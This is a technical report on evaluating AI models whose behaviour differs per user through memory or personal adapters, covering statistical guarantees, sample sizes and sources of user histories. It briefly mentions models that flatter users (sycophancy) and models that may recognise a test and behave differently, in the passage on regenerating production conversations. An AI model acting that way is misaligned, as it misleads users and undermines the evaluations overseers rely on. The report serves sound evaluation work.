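# How to test AI products in which every user has a different model

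## How one released model becomes a different model for each user

Many AI assistants store information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. Some newer systems also train extra weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour, for a particular customer. In both cases the developer releases one model, but its users end up with systems that behave differently. The developer therefore has to test more than the released model to know how the product behaves.

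Suppose two people ask ChatGPT what they need to buy to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT has nothing stored about the first person, but it has a record of the second person's camera, waterproof housing and two kinds of flash. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of a new memory system, shows ChatGPT's answers with and without such a record. Without it, the user gets a long general checklist and must work out which parts fit together. With it, ChatGPT names the user's camera and housing, recommends a specific flash trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will give automatic metering on both kinds of flash.

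### The effective model

What a given user actually talks to is the *effective model*: the released model together with that user's *personal state*. Personal state means everything that differs between users and alters behaviour, whether it consists of stored text or of weights. In symbols,

answer = F(W, s, x)

where W stands for the released weights, s for the personal state and x for the input. F stands for the whole process that turns these into an answer, including the software that looks things up in the user's records. (Assistants choose their words partly at random, so strictly F gives a range of possible answers with a probability for each.) If W and s stay fixed, what remains is a function from inputs to answers, and that function is one user's effective model. A *user variant* is the effective model of one user at one moment. With s removed, the same formula gives the *no-memory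 baseline*.

*Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of personalised language models, gives nearly the same relation. There, the answer depends on the query, a compact description of the user, and a memory built from the *user history*, the sequence of past interactions. In this report, the symbol s covers the description and the memory, as well as any weights that belong to one user.

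*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) treats the model and the surrounding software as one system, and distinguishes the state that the system could draw on from the context that the model receives when it produces an answer. This distinction is useful for testing systems that store text, because two accounts with very different records may behave identically on a question for which the software retrieves nothing. A developer can also change the behaviour of every account with a history by changing the retrieval software, without changing the released weights or anybody's records.

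### How persistent memory works

*Persistent memory* is text or records that a product keeps from earlier sessions and adds to the model's prompt in later ones. The model's weights don't change. The details vary by product, but the product extracts information from a session, summarises it, stores it, and later retrieves it for the prompt.

The system first extracts facts from a conversation. The 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory did this only during the chat and depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that goes through past chats and also picks up what the user mentioned in passing. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, saves topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default Claude does not store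 information about health, religion or politics, and it never stores government ID numbers or criminal history, even at the user's request. Because extraction is selective, a tester cannot determine what an account has stored from the user's messages alone.

The system then has to reconcile new facts with old ones. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a failure, in which the older list of memories could contain both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The newer process rewrites entries over time, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip after its date. This makes recommendations more sensible, but it also means an account's state can change while its owner isn't using it.

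AI products rarely store everything about a user in a single file. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Claude has short memory files, one per topic, and a separate memory for each project (a workspace for related chats). One person can therefore have several effective models in the same product, depending on which project is open.

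The model receives only the part of this material that a retrieval step selects. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 model could take in 1 million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Gemini therefore searches the user's data, then selects and condenses the results, a technique Google calls "context packing". ChatGPT searches the user's history only when stored context seems likely to help.

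Finally, the system adds the selected text to the prompt. The prompt is the single sequence of tokens that the model processes, and it includes the developer's instructions and the current conversation. Memory can also affect answers indirectly. For example, ChatGPT may use a stored location or diet when it words a web search, so two users' answers may rest on different search results. The next round of extraction draws on the new conversation, so an answer influenced by memory can affect what is stored later.

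Errors can enter at any of these stages, and Qiu's classification helps to locate them. Relevant state may be unreachable, the summary may distort it, the retrieval step may leave it out, or the model may receive it and fail to use it. Several of the known faults that Venkatachary lists for Gemini fit this scheme. When asked to summarize last month's activities, Gemini may draw on only a fraction of them. It may infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets, bought as a present for a brother, that the user likes heavy metal. Another fault fits less well. When asked to plan a trip to Australia, Gemini may build the itinerary around coffee shops because the user likes them. The stored fact is correct and reaches the model intact, but the model gives it too much weight, so checking the stored records alone would not reveal the fault.

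### Personal adapters and test-time training

A *personal adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on one user's data and adds to a shared model. The shared weights stay the same for everyone, and the system applies the user's adapter when they send a request. The adapter lets the user's data affect answers without any stored text in the prompt.

*Test-time training* updates some of a model's weights during use, on the input that the model is processing. These are called the *fast weights*, and the rest stay fixed. *Guardian Angel*, a proposal for a personal AI, suggests a related kind of updating, which would adjust a language model in real time as it works for its owner so that it learns what has happened since its training.

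### What a tester can do with each kind of state

A tester wants to inspect a user's state, take a *snapshot* (a frozen copy from one point in the history), rerun a question with the state removed, and know how soon the result will be out of date. Memory, adapters and fast weights differ on all four.

| | Persistent memory | Personal adapter | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a tester read it? | Largely, since it is text, but the user's view may be incomplete | No; it consists of numbers, and the tester has to infer their effect from behaviour | No, for the same reason |
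| Can a tester copy it? | Yes with access to all the stores; export tools may give only part | Yes, exactly, as a file | Only if the system can save the fast weights at a chosen moment |
| Can a tester reset it? | Yes, by switching memory off or clearing it | Yes, by running the shared model without the adapter | Yes, by restoring the starting values |
| Can the developer delete one fact? | Yes, but copies may sit in several places | Not reliably without retraining | Not reliably; restoring an earlier copy also discards everything learned since |
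| How often does it change? | During or between conversations | At each training run | While the model processes input |

The entries for memory need the most qualification because they depend on each product's controls. Claude's settings list everything in its memory by topic. ChatGPT shows a summary, and OpenAI states that this summary may omit details and that the sources listed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. An outside tester who reads the summary has therefore seen only part of s. Employees with access to the underlying databases can see more, but they also have to collect the past chats, files and connected apps along with the memory entries.

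Copying a state through the public tools is even less exact. Google's *Make the switch* explains that a user can bring memories to Gemini by asking the old assistant for a summary and pasting it in, which carries over the gist of the state and loses the rest. Claude also accepts imports, but Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls them experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Two test accounts given the same text may therefore end up with different states, so a tester has to check what each one stored.

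Resetting is easier. Claude users can switch memory off for one chat before sending the first message, and the system then neither uses memory nor searches past chats. ChatGPT offers an unpersonalised temporary chat, which leaves out memories and standing instructions. However, OpenAI reserves the right to use limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations, even in temporary chats. A temporary chat may therefore not be a true no-memory baseline for safety tests that use high-risk prompts.

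To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Deleting a Claude conversation does not delete the memory entries that came from it.

A single account can also combine several kinds of state, such as stored text and an adapter. Adapter developers expect this, and Luo and colleagues criticise existing research for analysing personalisation techniques one at a time. A test that removes the stored text but leaves an adapter running is not testing the baseline model.

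### What is in use at the end of 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have persistent memory. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported the latest redesign on 4 June 2026. It began with paying users in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to free accounts after cutting the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, and for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that ordinary chats and Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, share one memory. Gemini's memory of past chats is also on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, but the links to Gmail and other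 apps started as an opt-in beta. For all three assistants, the companies describe stored text and retrieval, and do not mention separate weights for each user.

Adapters are at an earlier stage. Quartz reported that Engram, a start-up that trains them for organisations, launched publicly in 2026 with $98 million in funding and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes the Microsoft 365 work as a pilot, and the agents for Notion and the models for Harvey as in development. In the launch announcement carried by Venture Capital Access Online, Notion's co-founder Simon Last spoke of "testing" Engram's models.

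Engram's adapters belong to teams, so colleagues in one workspace share a variant, but the company's longer-term aim is more personal. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin imagined a world where "everybody has their own model". Her co-founder Dan Biderman said that training would work equally well for individuals, but that teams were an easier place to start because they hold more context and collect it with more discipline. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that First Person Labs, which emerged from stealth in November 2026, also wants models to become more personal than today's assistants with memory. Both companies are describing what they intend to do, so for testers in late 2026, memory is the more urgent concern, and individual adapters are a possibility to prepare for.

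### What a release test suite covers

A *release test suite* is a fixed collection of inputs, with rules for scoring the answers, that a developer runs on a model before releasing it. A typical suite contains questions with known answers, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. It may also test for *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The developer compares the scores with the previous model's, or with limits set in advance, to decide whether to release the model.

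The natural way to run such a suite is on an account with no history. This makes the test repeatable and lets two models be compared, since only the weights vary. In the notation above, the suite measures F(W, s, x) with s empty. The result holds for new accounts and for chats with memory switched off, and probably for many everyday questions where retrieval finds nothing relevant. Applying it to anything else assumes that personal state does not affect the property under test. Luo and colleagues find this assumption throughout the literature, where researchers evaluate safety as if it were the same for all users. They object that even an identical answer, for example about the dosage of a medicine, may be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

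Developers do test memory itself. OpenAI describes evaluations of whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts, follows stated preferences and accounts for the passage of time. In one example, a vegetarian user asks for meal suggestions, and the test checks whether the dishes are vegetarian. A good score shows that the memory works, but not whether the same account still gets accurate medical information, or whether ChatGPT still refuses requests that it would refuse from a new account.

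There are too many variants to test them all. Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, each with some stored history. At any moment it has up to 1,000,000 user variants, and a test suite run on an empty account tests none of them with that history in place. If each account's memory changes once a day, the product goes through as many as 30 million variants in a 30-day month. Running a suite of 2,000 prompts once on every account would require 2 billion answers, and the tested accounts would change again the next day.

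## Choosing what to guarantee and how many users to test

A developer who cannot test every variant can test a sample of accounts and guarantee something about the rest. The developer words the guarantee first, because the wording determines how many accounts to sample and how many *probes* to run on each. A probe is a fixed test input given to many variants to compare their behaviour.

### One average, two different products

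The *user failure rate* is the share of probes on which one user's variant fails. If its mean over the assistant's 1,000,000 users is 0.1%, every variant could be failing on 0.1% of probes, or 10,000 variants could be failing on 10% while the other 990,000 never fail (10,000 × 10% = 1,000,000 × 0.1%).

If failures are spread evenly, a user who asks 100 medical questions has about a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If they are concentrated in 10,000 users, each of those users can expect ten wrong answers from the same number of questions, and everyone else gets none.

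A tester who runs one probe on each of 3,000 random users will see about three failures either way. The chance that a randomly chosen user fails a randomly chosen probe is 0.1% in both cases, so the results follow the same distribution no matter how many users are tested. The tester can tell the two cases apart only by probing the same user repeatedly.

There is evidence that answers in real products depend on the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When asked for company recommendations, the underlying models mentioned Tesla in 93% of answers with no user history, compared with 35% in the users' accounts. The first figure came from a programming interface and the second from the consumer app, so user history may not explain the whole difference. The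 study also measured how much answers varied, not how often they failed, so it doesn't show whether failures in such products are spread across many users or concentrated in a few.

### Six possible promises

The failure rate of user i is pᵢ, and the number of users is N. An *affected user* is one whose failure rate exceeds a limit L set before testing. In the table, L is 1%.

| Promise limits the... | In symbols | Failures spread evenly | Failures concentrated |
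|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of affected users | (number of users with pᵢ > L) / N | 0% | 1% |
| High quantile (here the 99.5th percentile) | smallest r such that at least 99.5% of users have pᵢ ≤ r | 0.1% | 10% |
| Mean over the worst few per cent (here 5%) | mean of pᵢ over the 5% of users with the highest rates | 0.1% | 2% |
| Rate in the worst group | highest of the group means | 0.1% | 0.1% to 10%, depending on the groups |
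| Rate of every user | largest pᵢ | 0.1% | 10% |

A quantile and a share of affected users are two ways of stating the same fact. If at most 0.5% of users have a failure rate above 10%, then the 99.5th percentile of failure rates is at most 10%. But a quantile can miss a problem just beyond its cut-off. In the case of concentrated failures, the 99th percentile is zero because exactly 99% of users have no failures.

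The mean over the worst few per cent avoids this gap because it includes everyone beyond the cut-off. In the example, it averages 10,000 users at 10% with 40,000 at zero, which gives 2%. In finance, this measure is called conditional value at risk. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) applies it to the clients whose data train a shared model. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms of language models, applies it to the worst 5% of prompts. A developer who reports "the worst 5%" therefore has to say whether that is 5% of users or of prompts.

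The mean is also ambiguous, because it can be taken over users or over messages. Suppose the 10,000 affected users each send ten times as many messages as anyone else. The mean over users is still 0.1%, but about 0.9% of all messages get a bad answer. This could easily happen with memory, since the heaviest users also build up the longest histories.

### Which harms suit which promise

The mean suits small errors that do about the same damage to any user, such as recommending a restaurant that has closed. The total damage then depends on the number of errors and very little on how they are distributed among users.

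Sycophancy is different because it does more harm when the same person meets it repeatedly. One flattering answer hardly matters, but a model that endorses its user's mistaken belief in one of every ten conversations may entrench it, so the developer should limit the share of users affected in this way. When the harm also varies a lot among affected users, as with wrong medical information, the developer can measure its severity by the mean harm among the worst-affected few per cent of users.

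A quantile suits ordinary quality of service, which nearly everyone should receive. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for machine-learning models, uses a quantile to score one of its tasks. The task is to predict star ratings from the text of product reviews, and a model's score is its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

To address discrimination, the natural guarantee is a minimum level of performance for the worst-served group of users, grouped by language or age, for example. The tester has to define the groups in advance but cannot assume which will be the worst. In another *WILDS* task, a model was trained to classify satellite images from before 2013. On other images from those years, Africa was its second-best region, with 69.1% accuracy. On images from 2016 to 2018, its accuracy for Africa fell to 32.3%, while its overall accuracy was 53.0%.

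Some harms are unacceptable even once, such as showing one user's stored records to another. Here the developer needs a guarantee that covers every user, and testing a random sample can't provide one because any untested user could be the exception. The developer needs a safeguard that works regardless of a user's personal state, and needs to search deliberately for accounts that defeat it.

### How many users to test

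Assume for now that the tester can establish without error whether a sampled user is affected. If a share a of all users is affected, the chance that n random users include none of them is

(1 − a)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for a gives the largest share that a clean result leaves plausible:

a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

When none of 300 tested users is affected, the bound is 0.99%. If the true share were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no affected users, which is what 95% confidence means here. The shortcut 3/n is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

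| Share to rule out | Users to test, with none affected | Affected people the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same sample sizes for harmful prompts instead of users. Reducing the bound tenfold requires ten times as many tests, so clean results are poor evidence about very rare harms.

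If the tester allows one affected user in the sample, ruling out a 1% rate of affected users takes 473 users. Allowing two takes 628. The tester has to choose between these plans before testing, because adding users after a failure until the numbers look acceptable would invalidate the stated confidence.

Showing that a new version is better takes far more users than bounding one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

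Guarantees about groups also require testing more users. If a group makes up 1% of users, a random sample of 300 contains about three of its members. If none of the three is affected, up to 63% of the group still could be. Suppose a tester wants to show that fewer than 1% of users are affected in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence that all 20 statements are true. Each statement can then have only a twentieth of the 5% chance of error, which takes 597 users per group, or 11,940 in total.

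### How many probes to run on each user

A tester sees only how an account answers a limited number of probes. If a user's variant fails 10% of probes, it passes all m independent probes with probability 0.9ᵐ. This falls below 5% at m = 29, so 29 probes give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the variant fails 1% of probes, the same chance requires 299.

Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because participants dropped out of longer surveys. If a user's model fails on 10% of probes, 13 probes would catch a failure only about 75% of the time. A developer who runs probes on snapshots can use more, because no participants have to complete them.

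Testing 300 users with 29 probes each takes 8,700 runs. In the concentrated case, the chance that every run passes is 5.7%. This is slightly above 5% because the sample may contain no affected user, or may contain one who passes all 29 probes by chance. Testing 313 users lowers the chance to below 5%. However, this result covers only users who fail on about 10% of runs or more. A user who fails on 2% of runs also exceeds the 1% limit, but 29 probes would catch that user only 44% of the time.

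A single failure does not prove that a user is affected. If every user fails 0.1% of the time, the 8,700 runs still produce about nine failures, nearly all on different users. The tester can run, say, 100 new probes on each account that failed and count it as affected if it fails three or more of them. Among retested users, this rule misses about 0.2% of those who fail 10% of the time and wrongly flags about 0.015% of those who fail 0.1% of the time. The probes have to be new because the tester selected these accounts for their failures on the old ones.

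### Why repeated probes count for less

If one user's variant has failed once, it is more likely than others to fail again, because the same personal state lies behind every answer. A second probe on that user therefore tells the tester less about the whole population than a first probe on somebody new. The *within-user correlation*, written ρ, measures how strong this effect is. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for texts by the same person as

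ρ = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

When every user has the same failure rate, ρ is zero. When 1% of users have a 10% failure rate and the rest have no failures, the variance between users is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099 and the total variance is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, so ρ is about 0.1.

The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the estimated mean. With m probes per user it is

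1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 29 probes and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 28 × 0.1 = 3.8. The 8,700 runs then carry as much information about the mean as 8,700 / 3.8, or about 2,290, independent runs. The confidence interval is √3.8 times, or nearly twice, as wide as one calculated without accounting for the correlation.

Real data can be worse. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation (ρ) within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Repeated runs of one user or prompt cannot provide more information than 1/ρ independent runs, which is ten runs when ρ = 0.1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times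 in one benchmark, so the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Neither study measured correlation within users whose model has a memory, so a tester has to estimate ρ from a pilot.

The best way to use a fixed number of runs depends on what you guarantee. The table compares three ways to use 8,700 runs. All three produce about 8.7 failures on average, whether failures are spread out or concentrated.

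| Design | Information about the mean, in independent runs (ρ = 0.1) | Users expected to fail twice or more, failures spread evenly | Users expected to fail twice or more, failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,700 users, 1 probe each | 8,700 | 0 | 0 |
| 870 users, 10 probes each | about 4,580 | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| 300 users, 29 probes each | about 2,290 | 0.12 | 2.4 |

Using one probe per user gives the most precise estimate of the mean but can't show whether failures are concentrated in particular users. Testing 870 users with ten probes each reveals that concentration about as well as testing 300 users with 29 probes each, and it estimates the mean more precisely. Using 29 probes per user makes sense when the tester wants to judge individual accounts or when setting up each snapshot is expensive.

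Kaur warns against putting the reduced number of runs into the formula for the chance of a clean result (no failures), because the design effect is only an approximation based on variance. In the running example, where 1% of users have a model that fails on 10% of runs, the true chance of 8,700 clean runs on 300 users is 5.7%. Treating the runs as independent gives 0.02%, and using the reduced number, 2,290, gives 10%. A tester should instead use a model that lets the failure rate vary between users, such as a beta-binomial.

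### Bounds on quantiles across users

The sample sizes above apply when the result for each user is yes or no. A developer who measures a rate for each user can use all the rates without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. The simplest method is to sort the users by rate. With 95% confidence, the highest rate among 299 random users is at least as high as the 99th percentile of the whole population. As before, this is because the probability that all 299 users fall in the lower 99% is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

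Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, extend this idea to the whole curve of quantiles. Their method sorts the observed losses (here, the user failure rates) and calculates, for each position in the list, how large a share of the population must lie at or below that value. It chooses these shares so that all of them hold at once with the stated confidence. The result is an upper limit on the quantile Q(u) for every u between 0 and 1, and with it a bound on any measure of the form

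R = ∫ ψ(u) Q(u) du

where the weights ψ(u) add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean. Weights of 20 above u = 0.95 and zero below it give the mean over the worst 5%, and putting all the weight on one point gives a single quantile. Because one curve serves them all, an auditor can ask for a different measure after the test without invalidating the confidence level.

Bounds on the worst few per cent are much looser than bounds on the mean, because the sample contains so little of the tail. If 300 users all have a measured failure rate of zero, it is still possible that 0.99% of the population fails every time, so the bound on the mean over the worst 5% is 0.99 / 5, or about 20%. With 30,000 users, the bound falls to 0.2%. In an image-recognition experiment by Snell and colleagues, the best guarantee was 0.055 for the mean loss, which was actually 0.048, and 0.419 for the mean over the worst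 cases, which was actually 0.207.

Later methods try to close this gap. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses L-statistics, which are weighted averages of the sorted losses. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* that the guarantee for L-statistics holds only as the sample becomes very large. Their method uses the n observed losses to divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. If future cases come from the same population, every way of distributing them among the intervals is equally likely. The method assigns each future case the highest loss in its interval and sets a limit that holds for the required share of these arrangements.

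Shi and colleagues compared the methods on medical images, photographs and short texts, using 200 cases for calibration. The methods from Snell and colleagues kept the risk within the limit in all 1,000 repetitions, more often than the guarantee requires. L-statistics did so in about 84% of repetitions, less often than required, and the new method did so in 90% to 96%. The new method therefore looks like the better choice for a test of 200 or 300 users, though the experiments did not include users with personal state.

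All these methods bound the measured failure rates, which differ from the true ones when each user gets only a few probes. With 29 probes, a user whose model fails once has a measured rate of 3.4%, even if the true rate is 0.1%. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that with enough users, a tester can correct for much of this noise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical method, which chooses the distribution of true rates that makes the observed counts most likely. The paper measures error as the average distance users' rates would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With t probes per user, this error shrinks like 1/√t for the measured rates, but like 1/t after correction as long as t is small relative to the number of users.

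Testing more users cannot make the correction fully accurate. For some populations, the expected error of any estimator exceeds 1/(4t), where t is the number of probes. With 29 probes, that is 0.86 percentage points. The even and concentrated cases differ by only 0.2 points on this scale, so for rare failures, counting the users who fail repeatedly is more informative than estimating the whole distribution.

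### Tested users and future users

Every bound so far assumes that the tested users are an independent random sample from the population that the guarantee covers. Kaur shows that without some such link between the tested users and the population, a test that finds no failures places no limit on failures among untested users. If an assistant fails only in accounts with more than a year of history, a test on month-old accounts will find no failures, however many accounts it includes.

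Small changes to a system can break a guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold for when a model should answer a question or abstain, with a permitted risk of 10%. When the prompt also asked for explicit reasoning steps, the risk rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold on reasoning prompts lowered the risk to 6.7%. Updating the software that retrieves memories changes every user's prompt in a similar way, so a developer should expect to repeat the test after each update.

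Statistical corrections exist for one kind of change, in which the mix of inputs shifts but the result for any given input stays the same. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by reweighting the tested cases to resemble the new population. For an assistant with memory, this could cover a shift towards longer histories, but not a new retrieval system, which changes the answers themselves. The correction can also make the limit much too loose. In one of the paper's tests, which moved from ordinary requests to deliberately harmful ones, the uncorrected limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, below the actual 0.00083. The corrected limit held, but at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the actual value.

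Users also may not be independent. Colleagues who share a team adapter share its faults, so testing 300 users from 30 teams may provide little more information than testing 30 independent users. The design effect applies here too, with the team as the cluster instead of the user.

### The case for and against averages

The mean failure rate takes the least testing to bound, and the bounds are tight. Finding no failures with just one probe on each of about 3,000 users limits the mean to 0.1%. This also limits how many users can have high failure rates. If the mean is at most 0.1%, no more than 1% of users can have failure rates of 10% or more, since otherwise they alone would push the mean above 0.1%.

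Averages also help detect changes that benefit the worst-off users but cause more failures overall. Suppose a developer replaces the product in which 10,000 users have a 10% failure rate with one in which all 1,000,000 users have a 1% failure rate. The highest user failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the total number of failures rises tenfold. A developer who promises only to protect the worst-off users could present this as progress.

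The objection to averages is that each user experiences only their own failure rate. A user with a 10% failure rate gains nothing from the 990,000 accounts that work. *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2020) makes the related point that a model fitted to the whole population during training works for people who resemble that population and is liable to fail those who don't. Personal state makes this more serious, because the same person meets the same fault repeatedly and has no other account to compare it with.

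In a chatbot example, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 candidate instructions for Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by current standards. They wanted at least 92.5% of its answers to stay below a toxicity limit. The instruction with the highest average helpfulness did not meet that requirement, and one of the answers it produced suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster. This is limited evidence against using averages, because the average measured helpfulness and the requirement concerned toxicity. Averaging the toxicity scores might also have exposed the problem.

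The arguments on both sides support guaranteeing both the mean failure rate and the share of users who are badly affected. For the assistant with 1,000,000 users, the developer could run one probe on each of 3,000 accounts and 29 probes on each of another 313, for a total of about 12,000 runs. If all of them are clean, the developer can state, each with 95% confidence, that the mean failure rate is at most 0.1% and that no more than about 1% of users have a model that fails at least 10% of the time. Up to about 10,000 users could still be badly affected, and lowering that limit to 100 would take about 31,000 accounts and 900,000 runs.

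## Sampling user histories

To test 300 user variants, a tester needs 300 user histories, because the history determines what the product stores. The tester can take the histories from real accounts or have people or models write them. Both the source of the histories and the way the tester selects from them affect which faults a test can find.

### Five sources of histories

| Source | Realism | Cost | Consent | Coverage of rare users |
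|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production accounts used with permission | Highest; the developer may also have the stored state itself | Low per history, once privacy safeguards exist | Depends on users' data settings; outside testers have no access | Good, except for users who withhold permission |
| Donated logs | High, though uploaded files may be missing | A few dollars per donor, plus recruitment and processing | Explicit, for stated purposes | Limited to people who sign up |
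| Public archives | Real messages, but mostly single conversations with older models | Almost nothing | Users agreed to publication | Poor for long histories |
| Scripted histories | Depends on the writer | Time for writing and checking | Not needed for invented people | Any case the writer thinks of |
| Simulated users | They react to the product under test, but are too tidy | Computing costs for every session | Not needed for invented people | Any profile, though the behaviour may be wrong |

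OpenAI already uses production conversations to test models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from which software had removed identifying details, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. This makes the model less likely to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for regenerated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

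The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and everyone who had not allowed this use of their data. The researchers also sampled messages rather than users, so someone who writes ten times as often is ten times as likely to appear. To learn about users, a developer has to sample accounts first and then take each account's history.

Outside researchers can ask users to donate their logs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people, who obtained copies of their data under the GDPR, the European data-protection law. Each donor received $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey, so 300 histories cost $2,100 before recruitment fees and staff time. The method also works for products other than ChatGPT. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used logs from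 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

The consent form has to cover what the tester plans to do with the histories. Karnam and colleagues do not share their logs with third parties, which could rule out sending the logs through another company's product. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned donors in its consent form that the researchers could not delete a history on request, because they kept no link between the person and the data.

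The best-known public archive is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations. It has 2.6 million users, but about 95% have only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues required their own donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and only 837 WildChat users meet that standard. WildChat is more useful for testing single conversations. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, and the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent production data.

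Scripted histories are dialogues that a person or a model writes in advance. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts with LoCoMo, an existing collection of dialogues that drift from topic to topic. Because real users often return to one concern, the paper adds 50 conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. Scripts can cover situations too rare to appear in any sample, but only those the writer thinks of.

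A simulated user is a language model that plays a person and talks to the product. Because it reacts to the product's replies, it can build up a history with a model that nobody has used yet. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a profile and a schedule of life changes, so the researchers knew the correct answer to every later question. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests an assistant over 99 sessions with four simulated users.

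Simulated users tend to make the assistant's job too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models tended to give all their details at once and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake, and the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained polite phrases, compared with 19.9% of real users'. Telling the simulators to be less polite narrowed some differences between simulated and real results.

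Neither study covered months of conversation, but the same habits would probably make a memory system look better than it is. A real user may mention a new job in the middle of a question about train times, whereas a simulated user is likely to announce it. Human annotators gave the simulated users in *AMemGym* 99.1% for conveying the intended facts. That makes the scoring reliable, but real users are unlikely to be so clear.

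### What real memory stores contain

Testers who write user histories or memories by hand need to know what real ones look like. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. They had logs from 80 of the donors recruited by Karnam and colleagues, and 65 of those donors had entries. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have counted a request worded differently as automatic.

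In the Columbia Journalism Review, *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reported that 28% of the entries contained sensitive personal data, but in the original paper that figure covers all personal data, which under the GDPR includes names. The law's special categories, such as health and religion, appear in 7% of entries, though 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

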